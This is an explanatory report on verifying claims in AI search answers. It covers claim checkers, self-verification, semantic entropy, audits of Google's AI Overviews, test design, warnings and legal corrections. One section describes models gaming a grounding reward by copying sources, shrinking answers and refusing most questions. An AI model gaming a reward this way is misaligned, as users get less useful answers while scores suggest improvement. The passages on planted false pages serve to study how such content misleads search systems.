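Splitting an answer into claims is not fully reliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran an automatic claim splitter twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers examined 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. Each claim must also make sense alone, so the software must replace "it" with "the starter" before "It must be registered" can be checked.

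A checker that finds no evidence for a true claim rejects it as if it were false. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. Among claims on which both annotators agreed, the automatic checker was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a filter built on it would delete many good claims.

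The meaning of "supported" also varies. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses citation quality to train research agents, counts a statement as fully supported when most of its information comes from the passage. A sentence with one wrong number could meet that standard, so an operator checking drug doses needs a stricter one.

### Revising the draft, or questioning it

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tried to repair unsupported claims instead of deleting them. Their system has a language model write questions about each point in a draft, runs a Google search for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. If the draft and the extract imply different answers, the model changes the draft as little as possible. In one case the draft dated Britain's national anthem to 1745, Encyclopaedia Britannica gave 1825, and the system changed the year.

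The wording of a search affects which sources it finds. When the researchers searched for a sentence saying that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated it. When they asked which state produces the most peaches, they found a newer article that named South Carolina. For the council claim, a search for the rules on home baking would be safer.

RARR raised the share of supported sentences in answers written by Google's PaLM model from 35.4% to 43.4%, and annotators judged that 90% of its revisions fully kept the original meaning. An earlier editing system reached 48.3% but kept the meaning only 16% of the time, often because it cut the text to one sentence. RARR still left more than half of the sentences unsupported, partly because it tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for or against it.

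Revision can also make a correct draft wrong. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page about reruns on another channel, MeTV, and changed the text to match. Similarly, if the sourdough draft had correctly said that no paperwork was necessary, a revision based on the mock news story could have introduced the error.

Chain-of-verification checks a draft without consulting outside sources. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer them from what it had learned in training, and revise the draft. This can work because a model often gets a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it directly. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names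 were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names.

On biographies, the method raised the share of facts that passed an automatic check from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the averages suggests that wrong facts fell from about seven per biography to three or four, while correct facts fell by less than one.

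Part of the improvement came from answering the questions without the draft in view. The score was 60.8 when the model wrote the questions and answers together while seeing the draft, and 63.7 when it answered each question without seeing it. The rest of the improvement came from having the model explicitly compare the draft with the new answers. In a separate test, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the model tends to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

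For very rare facts, a chatbot with web search still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers. But the method might well catch the council claim, since a model asked directly whether councils register sourdough starters would probably say no. An operator could run both kinds of check and withhold a claim when they disagree, although what a model learned in training is little help with obscure subjects.

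### How accurate support checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's test set contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing scores 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for a system that their company sells, level with the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026. Two fast models read every claim, a slower one joins in unless both are confident that the document supports it, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. The test includes 1,088 claims written by AI search engines, on which every version caught fewer of the unsupported claims:

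| Checker | Supported claims kept, all sources | Unsupported claims caught, all sources | Supported claims kept, AI search | Unsupported claims caught, AI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 69.2% |
| Fast model A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 91.9% | 55.2% |
| Fast model B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 90.6% | 58.2% |

To see what such rates mean for users, take 1,000 draft claims of which 110 are unsupported, roughly the share that Xu and colleagues measured in AI Overviews. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly removes 5% of the rest leaves 22 unsupported claims among about 868 shown. The AI search rates in the table give worse results:

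| Checker | Unsupported claims left | Supported claims removed | Claims shown | Unsupported share of claims shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly removes 5% | 22 | 44 | 868 | 2.5% |
| GauntletScore's rates | 34 | 126 | 798 | About 4% |
| Fast model A's rates | 49 | 72 | 867 | About 6% |

At GauntletScore's rates, more than 60% of the deleted claims would have been supported. That is a reasonable loss for claims about medicine but a large one for claims about bread. The gain could also be smaller in practice, because any checks a search engine already runs will have removed the easiest errors. In every row, a claim repeated accurately from satire counts as one of the 890 supported claims, even if it is false.

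A simple rule can reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. One of Hobbs and Hinson's rules, which compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source, caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Splitting the text into sentences and checking each one separately was more useful, because this could catch a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. It accounted for most of the full system's advantage on news summaries, where the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and fast model A caught 21.

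A checker can also search for pages that the draft did not use. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system in which a model with only 4 billion parameters plans web searches, summarises the results, searches again if necessary and gives a verdict. It correctly judged 76.4% of the real-world claims in a standard test, better than earlier systems built on much larger models. A new search could find a page that contradicts the draft's source, but in a data void it may just return the same joke.

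### Rewarding supported sentences during training

If a checker can score sentences, developers can use its scores to train the model that writes them. The obvious reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that models earn this reward by copying from the passages, since a copied sentence nearly always has support. When they trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B this way, copied text rose from 39% to 73% of its answers. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers that the model's responses contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

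Penalising copying moved the problem elsewhere, and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues therefore gave each sentence its own credit:

credit = A × B × max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

A is 0 if the model copied at least half of the sentence in runs of five or more words, and 1 otherwise. B is 0 if the sentence says nothing beyond the question, and 1 otherwise. p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. If A and B are both 1, the sentence earns 0.85 when p is 0.9, 0.26 when p is 0.6, and nothing when p is 0.5 or less. Training then favours sentences that earn more than the average for that question.

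Across four models and five sets of questions, this cut the share of sentences written by the models themselves that were unsupported by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators confirmed an improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

The method has a serious drawback for unusual queries. It made models refuse less often, even when the passages did not contain an answer. In those cases, the automatic judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

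Gains from this sort of training need independent confirmation. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five earlier methods for training models to be factual, and none fully reproduced its published results. On a shared test, none was substantially better than the untrained model. One of the rewards counted every claim that had evidence, so a model could score higher by adding true but irrelevant statements. The researchers used smaller training budgets than the original studies and a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the methods may do better at full scale.

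### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time it is asked the same question, and a system can detect this without any sources. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "two weeks", "14 days" and "a fortnight" would count as the same answer. Two answers went in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other.

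The method then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

In the simplest version, p(group) is the share of the answers that fall in the group. Suppose the question is how long a sourdough starter keeps in the fridge:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say two weeks | 0 |
| Nine say two weeks, one says a month | 0.33 nats |
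| Four say two weeks, three a month, two a week, one three months | 1.28 nats |
| All ten differ | 2.30 nats |

The system shows the answer if the entropy is below a threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the answer or searches again. The unit of entropy is the nat when the formula uses natural logarithms.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on models such as Llama 2 without giving them documents. The method gave a wrong answer a higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning. For longer texts, they split the answer into facts, wrote questions that each fact would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes failed. For a question about when a television service launched, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the model looked uncertain when it was not.

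The researchers call arbitrary wrong answers "confabulations". They say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Retrieval can cause such consistent errors. If all ten answers come from the same mock news story, the model will state all ten times that the council requires registration. The answers then form one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This false answer therefore scores as more certain than a true answer that the model gives nine times out of ten.

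An operator could vary the pages between runs as well as the random choice of words. If five of the ten runs left out the humour site and answered that no registration was necessary, the answers would split evenly and the entropy would be 0.69 nats. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this. As with RobustRAG, the method would also count against true facts found on only one page, so high entropy should prompt a closer look at that page.

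### The checks that Google describes

Google's November 2026 document, as reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, lists two automated checks that run before an AI answer appears. One blocks answers that could pose safety risks, break Google's search policies or "lack reliable consensus". The other compares the answer's claims with web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

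The errors that the second check can catch depend on which web results it uses. If it relies on the pages the model wrote from, the council claim would pass. If it requires other reliable pages to agree, the claim would probably fail, as would many true claims about obscure subjects. Google does not say which method it uses, or whether it responds to a failed claim by deleting the claim, writing a new draft or showing no summary.

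The company also evaluates its models before and after updates. Automated tests compare individual claims with both the information the model used and the pages the answer links to, which are not always the same. Before a significant change, human evaluators check whether the linked pages support samples of answers.

The document gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsupported claims the checks catch, how many good answers they block, or whether they work as well on rare queries as on common ones.

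### Delay and cost

Checking delays the answer, because the user cannot read a sentence until the system has checked it. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims on average. Checking each claim with two fast models would take 26 calls. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, about four claims in five also had to go to the slower model, which would add about ten more calls. The calls can run at the same time, so the wait need not be 36 times as long as for one call, but this does not reduce the amount of computing.

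Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. The method compares each new answer, in both directions, with only one member of each existing group. That takes 18 comparisons if all ten agree and up to 90 if they all differ, so the method takes the most computation on queries where the model is least certain.

Cheaper checkers are somewhat less accurate. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a system that combines ten small open models. It cost about one sixty-fourth as much as a leading commercial model and scored about 2.9 percentage points lower. Stopping early on easy claims also reduces the cost. In the GauntletScore test, the two fast models settled 20% of the claims on their own and were correct on about 98.7% of those.

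A search engine can check the answer to a popular query once and reuse it for everyone who asks, but an unusual query may never come up again, so the operator may pay for a full check that serves only one reader. To avoid making that reader wait, the search engine can show the ordinary links at once and add the summary above them when it passes the check, or leave it out if the check has not finished within a few seconds.

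## Measuring how often the answers are wrong

A new check or source filter is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate, so the operator has to measure that rate before and after the change. The result depends heavily on the method. Error rates published in outside audits of AI Overviews for early 2026 range from 9% to 61%, and both figures come from the same test.

### Claims compared with their sources

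Xu and colleagues, who found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, took their queries from Google Trends, a public list of popular and fast-rising searches. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, a crawler in Virginia collected the trending queries in 19 categories each day, typed each one into a fresh browser with no search history, and saved the overview and the pages it linked to.

The 55,393 searches returned 7,583 overviews, a rate of 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for questions, compared with 9.5% for other searches, and 84.3% for questions beginning with "how". It was 46.1% for hobbies and 7.5% for politics, so Google evidently limits overviews on some sensitive topics, though the rate for health (26.6%) was well above average.

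A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. The cited pages supported fewer than half the claims in 205 overviews and none of the claims in 64.

The WashU researchers call the 11% an upper limit because their crawler could not read some cited pages and reached others too late. But other errors could have made the figure too low. In a sample of 100 overviews, Grok's lists left out about 17% of the factual claims, and nobody knows how many of those were supported. People also checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which overstated the support for a claim.

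### Whether AI Overviews cite better websites

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites with PC1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of credibility ratings. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources than ordinary results did, and more low-credibility ones. They ran 11,372 queries from existing collections, covering 243 countries by late 2025. They took the credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources as high, medium or low, and counted medium as low.

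The difference in scales alone does not explain the disagreement. PC1 can separate two websites that a three-level scale puts together, but AI Overviews still scored higher, by 0.696 to 0.590, when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting.

The choice of queries and links probably matters more. Two-thirds of the trending queries were about sport or entertainment, and half of all the first-page links led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Those sites lower the first page's average credibility. The top result alone was more credible than the overviews' sources (0.777 against 0.740). The top three results were also slightly ahead, and the top five were almost level. Someone who usually clicks the first link therefore doesn't get more credible sources from the overview.

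Aral and colleagues used older questions from search logs and the question site Quora, and those questions may bring up fewer social media posts. Testing that explanation would require scoring both sets of queries the same way.

Neither result is much help in judging answers to unusual queries, because many of the websites those queries bring up have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covered only about a fifth of the domains in the study by Aral and colleagues, and PC1 covered 60% of the overview links and 49% of the first-page links in the other study. A county records office or a journalist's page about hot-dog eating would probably have no rating in either source.

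### Answers compared with the truth

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test whether Google's AI Overviews were accurate. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google and had GPT-5 compare each overview with the correct answer. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

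In some of the errors, Google misread a good source. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

Support from the linked pages got worse over the same period, with "ungrounded" answers rising from 37% to 56%. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives these as shares of all searches, but they are shares of the correct answers, as The Decoder and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* both report. The arithmetic agrees:

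October: 85% × (100% − 37%) = 54% correct and fully supported

February: 91% × (100% − 56%) = 40% correct and fully supported

Oumi itself calls 39% of the February overviews "trustworthy", which leaves 61% untrustworthy, although the headline of its article says 50%. A single unsupported detail could make an overview fail, so most of the 61% still answered the question correctly.

Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the trending-query study. One likely reason is that Oumi checked claims only against the passage each link pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi's figure is a reasonable guide to what readers find if they follow a link and read the highlighted passage. It doesn't reliably measure how often Gemini had evidence, because Gemini may have seen the rest of the page or other pages that Google did not link to.

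The 91% figure also has limits. Oumi assessed only overviews for which it could find every linked passage, so the figure does not cover all 4,326 questions. If a search returned no overview, Oumi tried again several times, so a question that was sensibly left unanswered at first could later count as an error. GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question, so it could mark an overview correct even if other details were wrong. For example, Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the right age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death.

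A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because three points is a third of the measured error rate.

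Google's objection about realism is fair if the 9% is meant to describe all searches. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than usual. That makes the test more relevant to unusual queries, but only to those about obscure facts. Every SimpleQA question has a definite answer, so the test doesn't measure how Google handles an invented saying or a false premise. It also doesn't measure how many people would have found the right answer from the ordinary links.

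### Errors per hour

News reports turned the 9% into a number of wrong answers with this calculation:

wrong answers = searches × share with a summary × share of summaries that are wrong

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. Sims's figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour is 10% of that, so it assumes a summary on every search, as does Search Engine Land's "tens of millions". Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed a summary on half of searches and got 616 million wrong answers a day. With an error rate of 9%, the hourly figures are:

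| Share of searches with a summary | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headlines | 51 million |
| 80% | Commercial trackers, autumn 2026 | 41 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 13.7% | Trending queries, spring 2026 | 7 million |

Every row applies the error rate for SimpleQA's difficult questions to ordinary searches. If the true rate for ordinary searches were 3%, each number would be a third as large. The calculation therefore supports an estimate of "millions an hour" but nothing more precise.

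### How often summaries appear

By October 2026 several companies that track search results were reporting summaries on more than 80% of searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* cites three of them, but SE Ranking's 82.5% covers only American searches for brands, and seoClarity's figure was about 62%. The share depends heavily on the sample:

| Sample | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
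|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, United States | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| 500,000 mostly commercial prompts (Peec AI) | April 2026 | 87% |
| Keywords without a brand name, United States (Ahrefs) | September 2026 | 78.3% |
| Keywords with a brand name, United States (Ahrefs) | September 2026 | 73.3% |
| About 100 million keywords, Germany (SISTRIX) | 6 November 2026 | 57.9% |

Peec's sample left out searches for a particular website, which rarely returned a summary at the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Data Looks Different For Commercial Queries*. The mix of queries also explains much of the gap between the two academic studies. Aral and colleagues got summaries for 67% of their American queries in 2025, but two-thirds of their queries were questions, compared with 8% of the trending ones. If the rates that Xu and colleagues measured for questions and other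 searches applied to that mix, the total would be:

0.66 × 64.7% + 0.34 × 9.5% = 46%

The difference in wording would therefore account for about 60% of the gap.

The growth during 2026 is real, because it also appears when the same searches are repeated. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that Ahrefs searched for the names of 100 large brands every week and found an overview in five of the 98 usable results on 1 July and in 63 of 100 on 30 September. In Germany, the SISTRIX figure had been about 30% in July, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Googles AI-Overview wird zum Default* (2026).

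Trackers count the results pages they collect, not the searches people make. Suppose a tracker follows ten keywords. Nine show a summary and get ten searches a day each. The tenth, a brand name, shows no summary and gets 910 searches a day. The tracker reports summaries on 90% of keywords, but users see them on 9% of searches. These figures also don't show how often summaries appear for unusual queries, since a tracker's list is unlikely to include a query that nobody has typed before.

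### Audits of news answers

Two widely quoted audits tested how AI systems handle journalism. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT Search to identify the sources of quotations, and it was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts, as Aral and colleagues recount. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines named the wrong news source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. These figures are alarming for publishers, but they are weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary answers because few people use a search engine to trace a quotation.

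In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge chatbots' answers to questions about the news, and 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. That total includes poor sourcing as well as factual errors. The 7% failure rate for chatbots in the NPR test came from different questions and a narrower definition of failure, so it is not evidence that chatbots have improved.

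### Why averages hide unusual queries

Suppose that 1% of queries are unusual and that 60% of their summaries are wrong, while the error rate for all other queries is 5%. If every query gets a summary, the overall error rate is:

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.55%

If the operator halves the errors on unusual queries, the overall rate falls to 5.25%. That 0.3-point change is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a test of each version needs roughly this many answers:

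n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In a test that mixes common and unusual queries, detecting a fall in the error rate from 5.55% to 5.25% requires about 89,000 queries for each version of the system. If the test contains only unusual queries, the fall to detect is from 60% to 30%, which requires about 40 queries for each version.

The overall error rate can fall while answers to unusual queries get worse. If 1% of queries are unusual, and a new model lowers the error rate on ordinary queries from 5% to 4.6% but raises it on unusual ones from 60% to 90%, the overall rate falls from 5.55% to 5.45%. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would release the new model.

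The large audits can't fill this gap. Xu and colleagues used trending queries, which many people are searching for, and acknowledge that these may not represent rare searches. Their sample includes breaking news, one of the six kinds of unusual query, but they did not report a separate error rate for it. The planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues covered data voids in more depth but not the other kinds.

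### Building a test set for unusual queries

An operator therefore needs a separate test set, with results for each kind of query. Each unusual query should have an ordinary counterpart, because a system that refused everything odd would otherwise get a perfect score. These pairs show the idea:

| Kind of query | Test query | Right response | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure subject | Who designed a particular village library? | The name in the village's records | Who designed a famous library? |
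| Data void | How much chalk should I put in soup? | None, or no summary | How much salt should I put in soup? |
| Coined phrase | "Never iron a wet trumpet" meaning | Nobody seems to use this saying, or no summary | "A stitch in time saves nine" meaning |
| False premise | Why did Sweden go back to driving on the left? | It did not | Why did Sweden start driving on the right? |
| Breaking event | Why did a bridge collapse ten minutes ago? | The cause is not yet known, or no summary | Why did a bridge collapse five years ago? |
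| Word that resembles a command | "Omit" | A definition | "Omission" |

Search logs are the best source of realistic queries. After removing personal information, the operator can sample queries that appear only once, have no good match or led to complaints. Staff can then write more of any kind that is scarce in the logs. They should also write down the acceptable responses before seeing any answers, since a grader who reads a fluent answer first can mistake it for an acceptable one.

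The queries need to be fresh, because a company can fix known failures one by one, as Bing did with NPR's, without fixing the underlying problem. Once test questions are published, pages discussing them can also end up in search results and training data. Testers can keep one private set of queries for comparing versions and write a new set for each round to check that improvements extend beyond the private one. To test with planted false pages, the operator should add them to a private copy of the search index, where they can't mislead the public.

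Each query also needs to be run several times. When Xu and colleagues compared successive searches for the same query on different days, Google was consistent in whether it showed an overview 96% of the time. But when both searches returned one, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the sets of links overlapped by an average of 16%. If a query produces a false answer one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time. Five independent runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching it at least once.

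The operator should record every run, including those that return no summary, rather than repeat a search until a summary appears. Runs with no summary belong in a separate column, because withholding a summary is right for some queries but wrong for the ordinary versions of those queries.

A language model can grade thousands of answers, but people need to check a sample of its decisions, including answers that it passed. Two people should grade the sample independently, without seeing the model's verdicts. The operator can then correct the measured error rate:

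true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 20% of answers, and the human sample shows that it catches 80% of wrong answers (its detection rate) and flags 10% of right ones (its false-alarm rate). The true error rate is about (20% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or 14%. The sample needs to cover all six kinds of query, because a grader that easily recognises random letters may still accept deadpan satire.

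The size of the test set limits what a good result can prove. If the system makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A perfect score on 300 queries is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%. With only 50 queries, that rate rises to about 6%.

Repeated runs of one query don't count as independent trials, because a query that fails once is likely to fail again. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same query, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly:

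total answers / [1 + (runs per query − 1) × ρ]

With 60 queries, five runs each and ρ = 0.6, the 300 answers give only about as much information as 88 independent ones. To rule out an error rate above 1% for each of the six kinds of query, the operator would need to test about 300 different queries of each kind, or 1,800 in all, and find no errors.

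## Warnings and corrections after an answer is shown

Some false answers will get past every check. The operator can still add a warning so that fewer readers believe them, or correct them before more people see them.

### Warnings in the answer

In the planted-page experiment, 149 responses used or cited the false page. Guerra and colleagues counted how many of them expressed any doubt about it. A phrase such as "unverified" or "not an official source" near the claim was enough, but only 40 responses (26.8%) contained one. The rate depended on the tone of the question:

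| Tone of question | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three | Planted content without a warning, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.6% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 19.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 25% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 29.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 41% | 15% |

The last column also takes into account how often the planted page appeared. Asking sceptically cut the chance of receiving planted content without a warning from 25% to 15%. That reduction is worthwhile, though people who are already sceptical need the warning least. The differences between models are less certain, because each of those percentages comes from only 13 to 21 responses.

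When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of responses instead of 31%. Someone checking a rumour should therefore use as few of its words as possible.

Every planted claim was false, so the experiment can't show whether models also put warnings on true claims. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are false, and a model adds a warning to 27% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. About 8% of the answers without a warning would be false, compared with 10% of all answers, so trusting only the answers without a warning would be hardly any safer than trusting them all.

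Google used to show banners above low-quality results. A search engine could also put one above a summary, but if it detects that its results are that bad, it should leave the summary out. Warnings are more useful in less clear cases, and they should give the reason for doubt. "The only source for this is the company's own website" is more helpful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

### Whether readers check

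Few people open the source links in a summary, which limits how often those links expose a false answer. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* cites a Pew Research finding that users clicked one in only 1% of searches that returned a summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. Summaries may not have caused that whole difference, because they tend to appear for different kinds of query. People can also check an answer by reading the other results or searching again.

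Opening the source helps when the model has misread it or added something, but not when the source itself is false. In the planted-page experiment, a reader who followed the link would have found the same claim, usually with made-up statistics and a neat summary. A new search in ordinary words would have been a better check.

Guerra and colleagues studied what the chatbots wrote but did not test how readers reacted to the warnings. An operator could test this by showing a warning to a random half of users. If 1% of people normally open a link, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,300 summaries with the warning and as many without. The operator should also ask some users what they believe afterwards, because opening a link doesn't help if it leads to a planted page. The test should include true answers, in case the warning makes people doubt them too.

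### Correcting one answer or a whole class

Readers and the people an answer describes can report errors, but a report helps only if someone acts on it. In a case decided by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, AI Overviews had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and "subscription traps" in January 2026. Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February returned much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

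A later version of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The court found that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the complaint, so the improvement may have been a side effect of an update. It also found that the accusations could return, which is a reasonable concern when the system writes new text for each search.

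According to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, AI Mode also falsely stated that a doctor in Aachen had received a suspended sentence for sexual assault. It had apparently confused him with another former senior employee of the same hospital. He complained in late August 2026, and Google replied that it had reviewed the complaint and would take no action. Several search terms produced the false story, so blocking one query would not have removed it.

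An operator could have responded to the Munich error in several ways:

| Correction | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact query | No summary for the publisher's name plus "scam" | A search for "subscription trap" may bring the accusation back |
| Lower the ranking of the linked page | The model may no longer receive it | The page was about another company and may be useful to people looking that company up |
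| Block the claim | No summary links the publisher to that company | The model can make the same mistake about someone else |
| Require a linked page to name whoever the summary accuses | The system removes the accusation, and similar ones about other people | It also removes true claims when a page uses a different name |
| Show no summaries about alleged fraud | The accusation cannot appear | Users lose correct warnings about real scams |

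Blocking a query or a claim is quick, so it makes sense as a first response, but only a change that covers a whole class of errors protects people who haven't complained yet. Requiring the linked page to name the accused would probably have prevented both German errors, because the main source for the Munich overview never mentioned the publishers and the articles linked in the Aachen case never named the doctor.

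The rule would not catch every mix-up. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's Copilot accused a journalist in 2024 of committing the crimes he had written about in his reports on German trials. His articles named him, but as their author. A better check would cover what the page says about the person as well as whether it names them.

Google already limits summaries on some subjects. In July 2026, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran almost 4,500 searches about three German state elections, as the news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*. AI Overviews appeared much less often for these searches than for non-political questions. Questions about opinion polls never produced an overview, while 40% to 50% of questions about parties and candidates did. Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it intended this difference.

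### The return of the glue advice

A corrected error can reappear when the summary draws on a new source. In June 2024, The Verge reported that Google was again recommending glue to users who asked how much of it to add to pizza, now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described this as a feedback loop in which more coverage leads to more wrong answers.

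The Verge's report shows that an article about an error can become a source for the same error. It does not show that more coverage makes the error more common, because it concerned a single query, and Fortune's searches for pizza, cheese and glue returned no overview. The new query also assumed that glue belongs on pizza and closely matched the wording of the news stories, whereas the original asked why cheese was not sticking. The leading question may have mattered as much as the coverage. Google could have separated the two effects by running both questions on copies of its index with and without the news articles.

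One of Google's fixes that spring was to use fewer forum posts, but that could not have prevented this answer, because the new source was a news site. The system needed to detect that the article was reporting the advice as a mistake. Checking whether a source endorses a claim or only quotes it would also help with fact-checks, which have to repeat false claims to correct them.

Google has made this kind of general repair before. In the 2000s, pranksters made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure" by linking those words to it from many websites. Roytburg writes that Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to prevent such "Google bombing". She also cites the marketing company BrightEdge's estimate that Google cut the share of searches with AI Overviews from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said the sample was unrepresentative. A cut of that size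 would have removed many false answers, but also a great many correct ones.

### The Munich judgment

Legal liability gives companies a reason to correct errors. The two Munich publishers won most of their case on 28 May 2026. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) instead dates the ruling to 12 June, when the press reported it.

When someone typed the company's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". An overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. The accusations drew on a law firm's warning about a different company.

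Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts normally require a search engine to act only once it learns of an obvious violation, because the web would be unusable without search engines, which cannot check every page. LG München I declined to apply this rule to AI Overviews. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview organised the material in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that people can use the web without such summaries and that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

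Google also argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. If they had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful.

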